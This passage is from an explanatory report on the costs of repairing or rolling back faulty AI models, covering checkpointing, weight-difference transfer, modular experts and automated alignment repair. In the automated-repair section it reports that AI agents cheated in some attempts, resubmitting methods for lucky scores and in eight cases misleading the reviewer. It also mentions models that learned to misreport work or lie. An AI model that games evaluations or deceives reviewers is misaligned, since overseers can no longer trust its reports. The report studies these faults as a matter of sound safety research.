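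Storing checkpoints costs very little compared with retraining. Suppose the invented company's base model, which took 120 days and $370 million to train, has a trillion weights. If the company keeps one full checkpoint every ten days of pretraining, a rollback repeats an average of five extra days of training, which costs about $15 million in compute. With daily checkpoints, it repeats an average of half an extra day, which costs about $1.5 million. The 108 additional checkpoints cost about $360,000 a year to store, which is worth paying if the chance of needing such a rollback that year is above about 2.6%.

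Saving also takes time. In the simplest arrangement, the chips stop training while the software writes the checkpoint to disk. If each save stops the run for *δ* minutes, the run crashes every *M* minutes on average, and the developer saves every *τ* minutes, the share of time wasted is roughly

$$\frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}, \quad \text{which is lowest at} \quad \tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

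A training run loses time saving checkpoints and repeating work after crashes, which happen on average halfway between two saves. If each save takes five minutes and the run crashes once a day, saving every two hours wastes the least time, about 8% of the run.

Saving checkpoints in the background avoids most of this waste. The chips copy their contents into the ordinary memory of the machines around them, which takes seconds, then go back to training while those machines write the copy to disk. If the pause falls to five seconds, the best interval between saves is about 15 minutes and the waste is about 1%. That would save about $200,000 on a run costing $2.75 million, like Olmo 3's. Ettinger and colleagues did save Olmo 3's checkpoints in the background, and they made several other changes to speed up training.

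Frequent saves mostly protect against crashes rather than against faults that come to light months later.

### Putting post-training back

After rolling back or repairing a base model, the developer has to post-train it again. This takes less staff time if the whole procedure is a script that can run on a different base model. Ettinger and colleagues worked out Olmo 3's recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-weight model, though they had to search for suitable settings again.

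Another method needs no training at all. The developer subtracts the old base model's weights from those of the finished model, and adds the difference to the new base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta'_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tried this at Meta. They took the difference that post-training had made to Llama 3 and added it to the base model of Llama 3.1. These are some of the results for the versions with 70 billion weights:

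| Test | Llama 3, finished | Llama 3.1 base plus Llama 3's difference | Llama 3.1, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |

Across twelve tests, the combined model and the finished Llama 3 each reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1's score. The method recovered what the old post-training had taught but added almost nothing to it, which would be enough for a developer that only wants its lost work back.

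In another experiment, closer to a repair, Cao and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 base model further on a document it had never seen, then added the difference in weights between the official post-trained model and the original base. The resulting model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the official model answered none. Its score for following instructions rose from 87.7 to 90.8, but one of its scores for using tools fell from 75.7 to 71.3. A developer could correct a base model the same way, with a little more pretraining, and avoid repeating the post-training.

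The method requires both models to have the same architecture and use the same tokenizer. It also transfers any faults that post-training introduced, such as a habit of misreporting work, because the difference contains them. The method therefore suits faults that began in the base model. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, so it is unclear whether honesty and refusals transfer equally well.

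The two base models also have to be closely related. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on 220,000 mathematics examples, then applied the weight changes from one checkpoint's fine-tuning to another. The last checkpoint, from the end of mid-training, solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. It solved 77.1% when given the changes from a checkpoint halfway through mid-training instead, but only 19.6% with those from an early pretraining checkpoint.

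Fine-tuning may also transfer poorly when a developer rolls back to a much older checkpoint. Lin and colleagues took the weight changes from fine-tuning the last checkpoint and added them to the one from before mid-training, but its score hardly changed, going from 24.4% to 24.0%. Fine-tuning the older checkpoint directly gave 60.4%, while adding the changes first and then fine-tuning gave 63.5%, so the earlier fine-tuning still helped. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes a related way of moving fine-tuning between releases, and warns that developers still have to monitor and validate the result.

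### Training parts separately

A developer could limit how much it has to redo by building the model from separate parts. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a finished 7-billion-weight model and trained separate "experts" for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They joined these to a frozen copy of the corresponding layers of the original model and trained a small router that sets how much each expert contributes to each token.

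The team then replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with RL. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Its chat score rose by 1.9 points, and no other category changed by more than half a point. The team had to train only the new expert and the router, and the router needed only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Training separate experts saves more as the number of skills grows. Suppose a developer adds ten skills one at a time, and training each costs one unit. Retraining on every skill so far at each step costs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units in total, while training a separate expert for each skill costs about 10.

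The combined model scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for repeating mid-training and post-training on all the data together. On chat, it scored 38.7, compared with 48.9 for the original model and 43.2 after full retraining. Averaging the weights of models that had gone through separate mid-training produced a model that scored only 6.5. Each added expert makes the model larger and more expensive to run, and changing the original model requires retraining every expert.

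The method also suits some faults better than others. A developer can replace a bad code expert, but lying about finished work could involve every expert. Morrison and colleagues also found that RL worked well only when it could change layers that all the experts share, so a fault could end up in those layers.

### Keeping records of data and rewards

The developer has to know what to change, whichever method it uses. Gnani had tested Evon before RL and knew which rewards it had used, so it could correct the language fault by going back one stage. The data behind a frontier model is cheap to store. Six trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, take up 24 terabytes and cost about $480 a month to store.

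Old data is also useful in the repair. When Morrison and colleagues trained their safety expert on safety data alone, it scored 96.9 for safety but only 19.8 for chat. When they mixed in general fine-tuning data like that used for the original model, it scored 94.6 for safety and 38.1 for chat. A developer that had lost its general data would have had to choose between safety and chat performance, or collect the data again.

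Even with complete training records, a developer has to train a model without the suspect text to test whether that text caused a fault. Ettinger and colleagues released all of Olmo 3's training data, so anyone can trace the model's reasoning back to it, but finding similar text there doesn't show that the text produced the behaviour.

### Automated repair

The labour of designing a corrective fine-tune is starting to get much cheaper. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

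The experiment covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again.

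The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. One test with no improvement brings the mean to zero, so a method had to help on all of them. The program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

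The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the leading method also beat the untreated model on a test the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used text generated by the faulty model. This is encouraging for frontier developers, who may have no stronger model to copy from.

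Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them after seeing the results. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the ability check, so the agents had very little to beat.

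An agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and five chips at $3 an hour add $720. The whole search therefore costs $1,680, about as much as 11 hours of one researcher's time, though this leaves out the people who built and checked the tests.

In a trial closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on a simulated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The checkpoint had already received some of that training, and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

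Anthropic published the study on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" faults. The agents need good tests, and when they had only one test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The study also doesn't show whether the repairs last through a long round of further RL.

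Trying many repairs makes it easier to pick one that only looks successful. Suppose all 150 attempts leave the fault in place, and each has a 1% chance of passing the tests by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78$$

A fresh test that the agents can't see removes most of these false successes, provided the developer doesn't use it repeatedly. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing.

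*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to cheat could produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research is hard to check. The invented company would be very exposed to such errors. If automated search cut the chance that its fine-tune would visibly fail from 30% to 10%, the expected cost would fall by $10 million. But if the search also raised the chance of an unseen fault from 5% to 6%, that would cancel the saving.

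### Rebuilding gets cheaper, and old models age

Better training methods also reduce the cost of rebuilding a deleted model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. The paper combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of ability. It then estimates how much ability rises with training compute when the method stays the same, and attributes the remaining improvement to better methods.

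Estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction. Much of this uncertainty comes from the first step, which used only three families of Llama models. If extra compute helps a model less than estimated, better methods must account for more of the progress. The Llama 3.1 family implies a twentyfold annual reduction, while the Llama 2 family implies only a fourfold one.

At the central rate, a model that cost $390 million to train would cost $65 million to match a year later. At the lowest rate it would still cost $390 million, and at the highest about $8 million. Some of the savings come from competitors' work, since Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications, rumours and models' outputs. But the rebuilt model would match the old one only in general ability, so customers who depended on the old model's particular behaviour would still have to adapt.

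The case against deletion weakens as rebuilding gets cheaper. In the earlier example, deletion was worthwhile only if the expected harm exceeded $3.9 billion. With a rebuild cost of $65 million, that threshold falls to $650 million.

Relatedly, stored models lose commercial value because newer models keep improving, and cheap storage doesn't prevent that loss. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, while the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. A leading model that isn't updated therefore falls 0.2 units behind in a little over four months. A developer that goes back to a seven-month-old version gives up about 0.32 units, almost as much as the gap between GPT-5 and the much smaller o3-mini.

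### Costs that stay high or rise

Faster training doesn't necessarily make a rollback cheaper, because developers may use the extra speed to train for longer. Ettinger and colleagues made their RL software four times faster, then ran RL for another 21 days after the first release. Post-training takes a growing share of compute, so a rollback to the base model could discard increasing amounts of work.

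Testing becomes a bottleneck when repairs are cheap to produce. Running 50 candidate repairs through the five agent benchmarks priced earlier would cost about $285,000, far more than the agents' time would cost. Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to appear only in tasks that last for days. If each of their 150 attempts needed a full day, five agents would take 30 days to finish.

Customers gain less than developers from these improvements. Cao and colleagues transferred the fine-tuning of a medical model from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Its score for following instructions rose from 52.3 to 75.4, but its score for clinical knowledge fell from 94.3 to 89.4. Such transfers could spare some businesses from fine-tuning again, but only if they hold the weights. Customers of a closed model still have to migrate fully. A developer also loses more for each day a model is unavailable when customers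 rely on it for more of their work.

Automated repair doesn't remove the need to find the cause either. An agent can raise a model's honesty score without discovering which reward caused it to lie. That reward may then affect the next model, as the reward behind OpenAI's goblins did. Shared scripts, datasets and weight differences can also spread one mistake across several models, each of which then needs its own repair and tests.

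The invented case gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Suppose better pipelines cut the compute for each response to a quarter, staff time to a fifth and the number of days to half, while testing costs and the profit lost per day both double. The chances of failure and the $1 billion harm stay the same.

| $ million | Fine-tuning now | Fine-tuning later | Training rollback now | Training rollback later |
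|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (*R*) | 0.1 | 0.03 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Staff (*S*) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Testing (*T*) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lost profit (*dL*) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Visible failure (*fN*) | 15 | 8.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen fault (*uH*) | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 68 | 61.5 | 50 | 27.9 |

The costs of compute and staff time fall most. A fine-tune that visibly fails also costs less, because the training rollback that follows is cheaper. Testing, lost profit and the risk of an unseen fault together make up 72% of the training rollback's expected cost, up from 36%, and the risk of an unseen fault alone makes up 81% of the fine-tune's. The training rollback becomes the better choice at a harm of about $220 million, down from about $580 million, so a quick fine-tune is harder to justify.
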